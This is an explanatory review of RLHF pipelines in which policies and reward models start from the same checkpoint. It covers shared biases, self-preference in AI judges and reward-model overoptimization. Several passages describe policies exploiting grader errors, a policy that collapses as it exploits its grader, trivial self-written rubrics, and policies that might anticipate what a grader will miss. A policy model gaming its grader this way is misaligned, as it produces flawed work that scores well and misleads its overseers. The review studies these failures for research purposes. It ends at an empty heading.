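# Policies and reward models that start from the same checkpoint: shared errors and whether the policy can anticipate them

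## How do a policy and its reward model come to share a starting point?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Training uses far more responses than people could read, so developers first train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those judgments by giving each response a single number. They then train the language model, called the policy, to score well with the reward model. Some developers instead prompt an ordinary language model, called an AI judge, to assess the responses. A "grader" is either a reward model or an AI judge.

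In the work that established RLHF for language models, the policy and the reward model began from the same checkpoint (a saved set of model weights that can be trained further) and were then trained separately. They shared this starting point for a practical reason, which follows from how the pipeline works.

### From raw text to a score

The pipeline begins with pretraining, in which a developer trains a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The result is a probability distribution, usually written $\rho$, that assigns a probability $\rho(y \mid x)$ to every possible continuation $y$ of a prompt $x$. The network represents each position in the text as a long vector of numbers, and its last layer (the "unembedding" layer) turns that vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

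Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model is still trained to predict text, but on a small set of demonstrations of the behavior the developer wants. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this stage and hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and compare outputs.

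The developer then samples several responses to one prompt and asks people which is best. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had people pick one of four. Ouyang and colleagues had people rank four to nine responses, since a ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the labels are noisy and no reward model could match every labeler.

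To build the reward model, the developer takes a trained language model and replaces its unembedding layer with a linear layer that has a single output, called the scalar head. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) read the score at the last token of the response. Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and a final vector of 1,280 numbers, so the head added roughly 1,280 random weights and the checkpoint supplied the rest. They say they started from a language model because a reward model has to understand language. On their two style tasks they got good results from 5,000 human comparisons, far too few to teach a network English from scratch.

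The standard training objective for a reward model comes from the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, a formula from 1952. In the notation of Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

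where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points to 88%. Training minimizes the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the labeled pairs, with $y_w$ the response people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. Only the difference between two scores enters the loss. One could add the same constant to both and nothing would change, which is why developers fix the zero point by hand. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for instance, shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

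### How the score moves the policy

If the policy simply chased the score, it would soon leave the range of text on which the score means anything. Ziegler and colleagues show what this looks like in a run that rewarded positive sentiment with no restraint: the policy produced strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily". Their remedy, which Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues kept, is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

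$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\rho$ is the model it started from, which in the two later papers is the model after supervised fine-tuning. The average of the logarithm under $\pi$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\rho$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement.

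This objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the average of $R$ under $\pi$ gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{opt}})$. The left-hand term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi_{\text{opt}}$. So the best policy is the starting policy, reweighted by the exponential of the score.

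The reweighting can be severe. Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to produce two responses, and the reward model scores one of them half a point higher. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the optimal policy would produce the higher-scoring response $e^{5}$, or about 148, times as often as the other. Actual training falls short of this optimum. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap after two million sampled continuations, though longer training largely closed it.

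When the policy and reward model start from the same checkpoint, that checkpoint enters this formula twice. It appears directly as $\rho$, the policy's behavior before any reward is applied, and indirectly through $r$, because the reward model was also trained from it.

Solving the same formula for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x)/\rho(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ term cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this relation to train the policy directly on the comparisons, with the policy serving as its own implicit reward model. The method needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training.

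When there is a separate grader, an algorithm has to turn its scores into updates to the policy's weights. The three OpenAI papers used proximal policy optimization (PPO). Because the score arrives only at the end of a response, PPO also trains a value function, or critic, to predict the reward from a partial response. The advantage is the actual reward minus the critic's prediction. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the rest, and it limits how much any single update can gain from a change. Zheng and colleagues count four models in such a run: the policy, the reward model, the critic and a reference copy of the starting model for the KL term. The critic is easy to confuse with the grader, but it only predicts the score that the grader will give. According to the tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the critic is often an extra head on the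 policy, but Stiennon and colleagues used a separate network initialized from the reward model's weights.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common choice in recent work, drops the critic. As *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) explains, it estimates the expected reward by the mean over a group of responses to the same prompt. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives the advantage of response $i$ in a group of $G$ as

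$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Four responses with scores 1, 2, 3 and 6 thus get advantages of about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. An error that raises every score in the group by the same amount doesn't change the advantages, but one that raises only the scores of responses with a particular flaw does, and GRPO then pushes the policy toward that flaw.

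Current practice has changed some of this. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the standard sequence as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then reinforcement learning, then on-policy distillation (in which a model trains on its own outputs under a teacher's guidance), and focuses mostly on tasks with verifiable answers. When a program can check the answer, there may be no learned reward model to share a starting point with the policy. The KL penalty is also optional. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) uses one SFT checkpoint for both the policy and the reference model but sets the penalty's coefficient to zero, so the closed-form optimum no longer describes the training target.

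Developers still use learned graders where no program can check quality. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a generative reward model, which writes its judgment as text, as the main reward in GRPO. The grader worked best when it picked the better of two responses. When it scored responses one at a time, the scores within a group fell within about a quarter of the available range. The developers also had to subtract a length penalty because the grader favored long answers. The first version of their recipe peaked early, then collapsed as the policy exploited the grader.

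### Why there are two networks

Developers keep the policy and reward model as separate networks even when both begin as the same one. Ziegler and colleagues set out instead to train a single network with several heads that would both write text and score it. This would save computation, because the two roles could share most of their internal calculations. They also thought the extra training might keep the reward model "strong enough that the policy cannot exploit it".

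Several attempts to train the policy and reward model as a single network failed because the reward model had at most 60,000 labeled samples, while the policy went through two million episodes. To keep its scoring from getting worse during that much policy training, the network had to train on the same labels many times, and it overfitted to them. The separation that became normal in RLHF therefore began as a fix for overfitting, and errors shared by the two models were not part of the explanation.

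In the runs where they went on collecting labels, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times as the policy drifted away from the shared checkpoint $\rho$. Each time, they started the reward model from $\rho$ again and attached a new, randomly initialized head.

Stiennon and colleagues split the policy and reward model later, after fine-tuning a model on Reddit posts and their summaries. Both started from that fine-tuned model, so they shared supervised training as well as pretraining, including whatever the model had learned from the Reddit data. In the experiments, at 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, the policy, reward model and critic were all the same size.

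InstructGPT (Ouyang et al.) used a single reward model of 6 billion parameters to train policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion, so only the 6-billion policy could have shared its starting checkpoint. Reward models of 175 billion could reach a lower validation loss, but their training was less stable and they needed much more compute to run. The paper is inconsistent about where the 6-billion reward model started. The main text says it started from the SFT model. The more detailed appendix says the final version started from a 6-billion GPT-3 that the team had fine-tuned on public language datasets, "mostly for historical reasons", and that starting from plain GPT-3 or the SFT model gave similar results.

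That remark is the closest these early papers come to testing initialization, but it is limited evidence. All three starting points descend from GPT-3, so the comparison doesn't include models from other families. "Similar results" also refers to the reward model's overall quality. Two reward models can be equally accurate and still make errors on different responses, and none of these papers measured whether starting the reward model from a checkpoint closer to the policy's made its errors more like the policy's.

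### Degrees of sharing

"Same starting point" can mean several things, and the arrangements run from complete identity to a faint resemblance.

| Degree | What policy and grader have in common | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | Every parameter | The prompt, or the role in which the model runs |
| One checkpoint | Every parameter at the start, apart from the grader's new head | Whatever separate training has changed since |
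| One family, different sizes | Developer, design and most of the pretraining text | All parameters, from the first random draw onward |
| Pretraining data only | Overlapping text, mostly from the web | Developer, design, parameters and later training |

The policy and the reward model can also share one set of weights. Ziegler and colleagues could not get this to work, but it has returned in another form now that a language model can act as a judge without a scalar head. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes "self-rewarding" schemes, in which a model generates its own training rewards, and "meta-rewarding" schemes, in which it also judges its own judgments. In an early large-scale case, DeepSeek-V3 supplied feedback on itself for open-ended questions, and its developers used voting over several verdicts to make the result more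 stable (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Voting over six verdicts raised its average on RewardBench, a test of agreement with known preferences, from 87.0 to 89.6. Voting can cancel a model's random errors, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

*AudioRSI* (2026), on models that reason about sound, takes the idea furthest. The critic, or grader, is a copy of the policy's weights prompted to choose the better of two reasoning paths. Each path's score is the average result of its comparisons with the others in its group. The developers add this score to a reward for a correct final answer, so it mainly separates paths that receive the same answer reward. If the copy stayed fixed while the policy kept training, the method would soon belong under "one checkpoint" instead.

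In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), the policy writes a list of criteria and then an answer, and part of its reward depends on whether the answer meets those criteria. The paper notes that the policy could write a few trivial criteria and satisfy them. A second reward, based on an independent rubric, is meant to prevent this.

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) directly compares a policy with its own grader, using a model that critiques its mathematical reasoning as it goes. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model marked 4% of its work as wrong, when the true share was 29%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate critiques raised the share it marked wrong to 21%. Because critique training made such a difference, the early leniency was probably partly habit rather than an inability to find the errors. The researchers saw no robust gains when they tried using the step-by-step critiques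 as a reward.

Stiennon and colleagues still provide the clearest example of a policy and reward model that start from one checkpoint, with Ziegler and colleagues close behind. Self-grading has not replaced the two-model design. *CriticGen* (2026) trains one model to score and rewrite its own answers, but notes that methods in the RLHF tradition typically keep evaluation and generation separate. Malik and colleagues even advise that the reward model share the policy's lineage, meaning the chain of checkpoints it descends from.

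A policy and its reward model can come from the same model family but differ in size, and InstructGPT is the documented case. Its 175-billion-parameter policy and 6-billion-parameter reward model were both GPT-3 models, but neither descends from the other and their weights don't correspond. Any errors they shared must have come from similar data and training. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter policy was more closely related to the same reward model, since both came from GPT-3 at that size. Comparing the errors each policy shared with the reward model would have been informative.

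A policy and its reward model may share little more than pretraining data, and public reward models make this arrangement easy. Zheng and colleagues released theirs in 2023 and claimed that they generalize well across models, which would spare other developers the cost of new labels. The top reward models on Malik and colleagues' benchmark include ones built on Llama, Qwen and Gemma, which come from three different companies. A developer who uses a Llama-based reward model to grade a Qwen policy has two networks that share little beyond large amounts of the same web text and, perhaps, similar preference data.

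A reward model can be even less closely related to its policy. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues took the reward from a small classifier of Amazon product reviews. People preferred the policy trained on human comparisons to the one trained on the classifier in 77% of contexts. This is only weak evidence about the effect of a shared starting point, because the classifier had also learned a different task from the policy's.

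### Common ignorance and knowledge of the grader

Two networks from one checkpoint may fail together in two ways that look alike from outside.

The simpler kind of shared error is a correlated blind spot, or common ignorance, which is a flaw in responses that neither model detects. Suppose much of the web gives the wrong year for a minor treaty. The policy writes the wrong year, the reward model scores the answer highly, and nothing in either network marks the year as false.

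A policy anticipates its grader's mistake when it represents both a flaw in its output and the fact that the grader will miss it. Suppose a policy writes a function that crashes on an empty list. It anticipates the mistake if its internal state encodes both the crash and the fact that this grader never checks empty lists. A shared starting checkpoint could plausibly help with this, since the policy once had the same weights that the grader was trained from. It could also hinder anticipation, because a policy that inherited the grader's failure to detect a flaw cannot represent that flaw.

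A policy can learn through reinforcement learning to exploit a grader without anticipating its judgments. The summarizers trained by Ziegler and colleagues copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Some labelers seem to have used copying as a quick check of accuracy. The researchers suggest, as one possible explanation, that the original model sometimes copied, that its copied summaries were accurate, and that training reinforced what scored well. This could happen without the policy representing the labelers or their shortcut. A flawed response with a high score is therefore weak evidence for anticipation, however often it recurs. Stronger evidence would require testing whether the policy itself can identify the response as flawed and predict the score the grader will give it.

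## Do reward models inherit biases from the model they are built on?

The language model that a reward model starts from is called its base model. In two papers, a group of researchers based mainly at the University of Oxford tested whether reward models trained on the same comparisons score responses alike when their base models differ. They found lasting differences, which indicates that preference training did not fully erase the base models' leanings.

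### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for a reward model built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for one built on Google's Gemma 2. Because the search ranks every one-token answer, it can't miss a high-scoring one the way sampling can.

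The researchers examined ten open reward models that ranked high on RewardBench, six built on versions of Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2. One developer had trained two of them on the same preference data. Of these two, the Gemma-based model scored variations of "love" highest, and the Llama-based model scored variations of "freedom" highest.

They then measured how closely each pair of models agreed on the ranking and looked for what predicted the agreement. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), the group's follow-up by Christian, Thompson and colleagues, reports that base model alone explained 27% of the variance. This probably overstates the base model's influence. When the researchers added developer, parameter count and RewardBench rank to the regression, rank accounted for most of the effect. The best-fitting version kept only rank (coefficient 0.69) and base model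 (0.05). The sample also makes these factors hard to separate, because three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion parameters and ranked in the top five, while no Llama model had more than 8 billion or ranked above tenth.

In the 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues studied the same ten reward models but narrowed the focus to which kinds of words each family ranks higher. They took the words from dictionaries that psychologists had compiled and validated. The main one covers the "Big Two" dimensions of value. Agency words concern individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion words concern relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). The team also expanded the set of questions to 54, with small changes of wording. Half ask for the best thing and half for the worst.

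On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The effect sizes (Cohen's $d$) were 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the averages were about four-tenths of a standard deviation apart, which the researchers call a medium effect. On the negative questions, which asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. This matters because a model that simply gave agency words high scores in any context would have ranked them higher on these questions too.

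A second dictionary, covering five moral concerns, gave less clear results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher as answers to questions about the best thing, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. The difference reversed on the negative questions, as expected, only for care. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher under both framings, so the difference may reflect a general tendency to score certain words highly, whatever the question.

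The Llama-based models leaned toward agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. Their ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. The Gemma-based models' top ten averaged five communion words and no agency words.

The question of the greatest thing ever has no correct answer, so none of this shows that either family is wrong. The 2025 paper does include a rough human comparison, the rankings of 12,515 users of EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. Christian and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. It averaged 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking but 0.55 between two reward models. "Black people" ranked about 203rd in the human ranking and 6,591st on average across the reward models,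 out of more than 7,000 items. The website's users are not a representative sample of people, but a drop that large in the average across both families is unlikely to come from the choice between Llama and Gemma. The researchers suspect it comes from the preference data, where mentions of identity groups appear disproportionately in rejected responses. Reward models can therefore share a bias that they did not get from a common base.

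The main tests also use single words, whereas policies write paragraphs. The 2025 paper used a gradient-guided search to find high- and low-scoring strings of several tokens. These showed similar patterns, but the paper presents this as a proof of concept and did not formally test its main hypotheses on longer text.

### The same lean in the base models

The ten reward models came from several developers who used different data and recipes, so their differences may not have come from the base models. Christian and colleagues therefore tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B directly, ranking 82 nouns by the log-probability each model gave them as answers to the 54 questions. The Llama model ranked agency words higher, the Gemma model ranked communion words higher, and the negative questions reversed the order, as they had for the reward models. The same interaction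 appeared in the versions without instruction tuning, so at least part of the difference arose in pretraining.

A policy and a reward model that both start from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct would therefore begin with the same bias toward agency, which would affect what the policy writes and what the reward model scores highly.

How the bias gets into the reward score is less clear. A language model's log-probabilities come from its unembedding layer, which most reward models lack, so the bias must be present in the earlier layers, in a form that a new scalar head can pick up from preference data. The researchers leave the mechanism to future work on the networks' internals.

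To compare whole vocabularies instead of dictionary words, they used the relation between reward and policy that underlies direct preference optimization. It holds for any two models that assign some probability to every response, even if neither was trained from the other. Model $\pi_2$ is the optimal result of training $\pi_1$ on the reward

$$r_{1\to 2}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

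where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. This is called an implicit reward. Nobody trained Gemma into Llama, but the log-ratio of the two describes the reward that would have done it, and one can rank every token by that reward just as in exhaustive token search.

The raw log-ratio has a practical flaw. Suppose one model gives a fragment of computer code a probability of $10^{-12}$ and the other gives it $10^{-9}$. The log-ratio is 6.9, although neither model would ever produce the fragment. A word whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 gets a log-ratio of only 1.4. The researchers fixed this by multiplying the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

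$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the token's probabilities under the first and second model, and MWLR stands for mixture-weighted log-ratio. The word now scores 0.35 and the code fragment almost exactly zero.

They checked the measure on a case where they knew the answer. They fine-tuned a copy of Gemma 2 2B to answer the questions with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and then compared the copy with the original. On held-out questions in the same chat format, all ten words were in the measure's top ten.

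On the "greatest thing ever" question, the implicit reward that leads from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B ranked "Freedom" first of 85,517 tokens and "Love" second to last, above only a formatting mark. The researchers repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion). "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time, and the gap generally grew with the size of either model. Some of that growth may only reflect confidence, since a model that puts most of its probability on one word produces larger scores on this measure. The consistent ranking across sizes is harder to dismiss, though all 21 comparisons use the same question.

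### How much of the lean preference training removes

The public reward models differ in much more than their base, so Christian and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct, using the same data, settings and Bradley-Terry loss for both. One set of runs used Skywork v0.2, which has about 77,000 preference pairs. The others used subsets of Unified Feedback, ranging from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. The researchers saved each model every 1,000 steps and ran the full token search on every saved version.

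In the Skywork runs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the first checkpoint. It narrowed over the first four checkpoints, then leveled off about a third of the way through training without closing. The two models moved toward each other. The Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama model raised its scores for "marriages" and "families" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision".

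Training on more data reduced the difference between the Llama and Gemma models, and training on about 100,000 pairs or more largely removed it. The source of the data had little effect.

The figure of 100,000 doesn't apply to other base models. In an exploratory run, the researchers trained a third reward model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and it leaned toward communion even more strongly than the Gemma one. During the Skywork training, its gap from the other models did not narrow and may have widened. The gap between Qwen and Llama remained at the largest amount of data they tried.

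Even a large amount of training data may not remove biases inherited from the base model. Two public reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Gemma, still showed a striking gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Both keep the base model's unembedding layer, and a regularizer (an extra term in the loss) preserves their ability to generate text. This could plausibly preserve the base model's leanings too, but no one has trained the same models without the regularizer to find out.

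The training curves from the controlled runs come from one question, which limits how far the results generalize. The runs also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, so training that updates every weight might remove more of the lean. But the data and settings were the same across runs, so only the base model can explain a difference between the reward models. This makes the experiment much stronger evidence of inheritance than the 27% figure.

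### Do graders favor text their base model finds likely?

A bias toward agency affects certain words, but a reward model could also inherit a much broader tendency to overrate any text its base model assigns high probability. If the policy started from the same checkpoint, the text it was most likely to write would largely be text the reward model overrated.

Christian and colleagues compared reward models' scores for words with how often each word occurs in English. More frequent words scored higher in all ten models for the "best thing" question, in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". Because positive words are common in English, they also controlled for sentiment. The effect then appeared in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". They suggest that the pretrained model's probabilities may be influencing the reward. But overall frequency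 is a crude measure of how likely a model is to produce a word after a particular prompt. A closer test would compare each reward model's scores with its own base model's log-probabilities.

Researchers have run that kind of test on AI judges, using perplexity. For a response of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Text that a model predicts well has low perplexity.

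Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that low perplexity explains why AI judges overrate their own responses. They used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared responses from two models. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest self-preference among the eight judges.

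OpenAI did not make GPT-4's perplexities available, so Wataoka and colleagues tested the perplexity explanation on six open models. For each judge, they grouped pairs of responses by the difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and people chose the first response. Four of the six judges favored low-perplexity text more strongly than people did. Most behaved much the same whether or not they had written one of the responses, which suggests that familiarity matters more than authorship. In later tests, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favored low-perplexity text more strongly than people did.

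One judge, Oasst-pythia-12b, fits the explanation badly. It had lower perplexity on its own responses and favored low-perplexity text more than people did, so it should have overrated itself, but by the measure used for GPT-4 it slightly underrated itself. Familiarity evidently influences a judge's choices but doesn't fully determine them.

The follow-ups from 2026 mostly had similar results. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined judges that chose between answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between preference and the difference in log-perplexity. That difference therefore accounted for about 9 to 16% of the variance in preference. At equal perplexity, the judges still favored some languages over others.

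*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined nine open judges that checked responses against lists of criteria. If low perplexity were the whole cause of self-preference, the bias should disappear among responses with similar perplexity to the judge. In the quarter of responses with the lowest perplexity, the self-preference ratio (1 means none) was still 1.48 on a set of coding problems, but only 1.03 on medical questions. On the coding problems, it reached 1.88 for responses that the judge identified as its own.

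*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed stylistic cues by having judges evaluate choices made by themselves or other models. The paper argues that a judge's own choices should still be the most familiar to it, but self-preference was not significant after controlling for the quality of the choices and the severity of the judge. Labeling the choices with who made them did change the scores, which familiarity cannot explain because the material was identical.

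AI judges' preference for familiar text is thus probably real, moderate in size and only one of several causes of self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites two more studies from 2024 as support. Stureborg and colleagues link familiarity to inconsistent judging, and Oi and colleagues link likelihood to biased scores. All of this evidence concerns language models prompted to judge, which keep their unembedding layer and answer with a token. Trained reward models do neither, and the main evidence about them is still the word-frequency result.

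### Does the inheritance reach the trained policy?

Christian and colleagues infer an effect on policies from the top-scoring tokens, which training should favor most, but they did not train any policies. They also cite concurrent work by Murthy and colleagues (2026), who followed conflicts between values in language models through RLHF. Differences between base models were again largest at the start and narrowed without disappearing.

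*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) describes a method that can be used to compare the policies themselves, though it was built for another purpose. PoEM predicts the policy that reinforcement learning on a new reward would produce, using only policies already trained on other rewards. It represents each trained policy by its log-ratio to the starting model, which is again the implicit reward. It finds the weighted sum of those log-ratios that best fits the new reward on a small set of responses, then uses the same weights to combine the policies as they generate text. If policies trained on one group of graders predict the policy trained on another grader well, training on those graders must shift policies in similar directions.

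Hamidieh and colleagues started every policy in their reward-model experiments from Qwen3-0.6B. Their main target was a policy trained on Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, which is built on Llama 3.1. They tried to predict this policy from two groups of reward models. In a separate experiment, they took four Llama-based reward models and predicted the policy trained on each one from the other three.

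| Graders used for the prediction | Base models | Preference data | Share of the reward gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five smaller Skywork reward models | Three Qwen3, two Llama 3.2 | Same as the target's | All of it |
| Nine public reward models from other groups | Mostly unrelated to the target's | From other groups | 0.60 |
| Three Llama-based reward models, predicting a fourth | Same family as the target's | From different developers | 0.56 to 0.83 |

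The first two rows are the fairest comparison because they have the same target. A combination of the five Skywork graders also explained 87% of the variation in the target grader's scores among responses to the same prompt, compared with 55% for the nine other graders. Three of the five Skywork graders had a different base from the target, yet the group predicted the target almost perfectly. Shared preference data seems able to make graders push a policy in much the same direction even when their bases differ.

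We can't yet conclude that data matters more than the base model, because the Skywork graders also share a developer and a training recipe with the target, and they are better graders than the outside ones. They scored 61 to 76 on RewardBench 2, compared with 26 to 58 for the four of the nine outside graders with a listed score and 84.1 for the target. The outside group also includes a specialist in mathematics and one in creative writing. Within the Skywork group, the regression put most of its weight on the policy trained on the 3-billion-parameter Llama grader and the rest on the one trained on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen grader, as we would expect if the base model had an effect. This is only a hint, because a regression can shift weight between two predictors that agree closely without changing the fit much.

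The third row comes closest to holding the base model constant while varying the data. Hamidieh and colleagues report that these four graders largely agree. But they might agree because their developers used overlapping preference data, or because all four are fairly accurate, as their high RewardBench rankings suggest. No experiment in the paper varies the base model and the data separately.

These results also don't contradict the lean toward agency or communion. Reward models can agree on 87% of the variation in scores for whole responses and still differ by base model in the remaining 13%. Such differences may shrink during policy training. Among ten policies trained from one checkpoint on diverse reward models, the other nine policies' log-ratios explained a median of 88% of the variation in the tenth's, while the other nine reward models' scores explained only 50% of the variation in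 the tenth's.

One of the five Skywork graders was built on Qwen3-0.6B, the model all the policies started from, so that run is close to a case of shared initialization. The paper does not discuss it separately. The Skywork graders share the same preference data but have two different bases, so counting agency and communion words in the outputs of policies trained on them would also be a good way to look for inherited values.

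## What does training do with a bias that policy and grader share?

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever the grader scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake. If training continues long enough, the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this overoptimization. Since 2022 they have mostly measured it by using another reward model's scores as a proxy for true quality. This works badly for shared biases, because the other reward model may have them too.

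### The founding measurements

Collecting human judgments at every stage of many training runs would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a model. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" reward model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. The researchers trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimized policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

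They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone, draws $n$ responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 samples. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed two simple curves:

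$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta_g d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta_g \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta_g$ differ between the two methods, and $\beta_g$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient $\beta$. In both formulas, the gold score rises, peaks and then falls. For best-of-n, it peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta_g)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near the start, where its slope is infinite.

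One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the gold model. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about tornadoes, which scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the gold model.

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. In reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fit every proxy size, while $\beta_g$ fell as the proxy grew, so the peak was higher and came later. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

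The size of the policy mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but the two peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. If the larger policy had been better at finding the proxy's mistakes, it should have peaked earlier or shown a wider gap. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this result rests on only two policy sizes.

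Gao and colleagues attribute the curves to two kinds of error. The first is noise in the proxy. Selecting for high proxy scores partly selects for errors that happen to raise the score, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score. Under simple assumptions, noise alone would never make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to a second kind of error, which appears when the policy's responses no longer resemble the ones the proxy was trained on. They did not expect policies to manipulate the proxy deliberately, because they considered their models too weak for it, so their curves describe policies that exploit the proxy's errors without anticipating them.

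### What later work confirmed and revised

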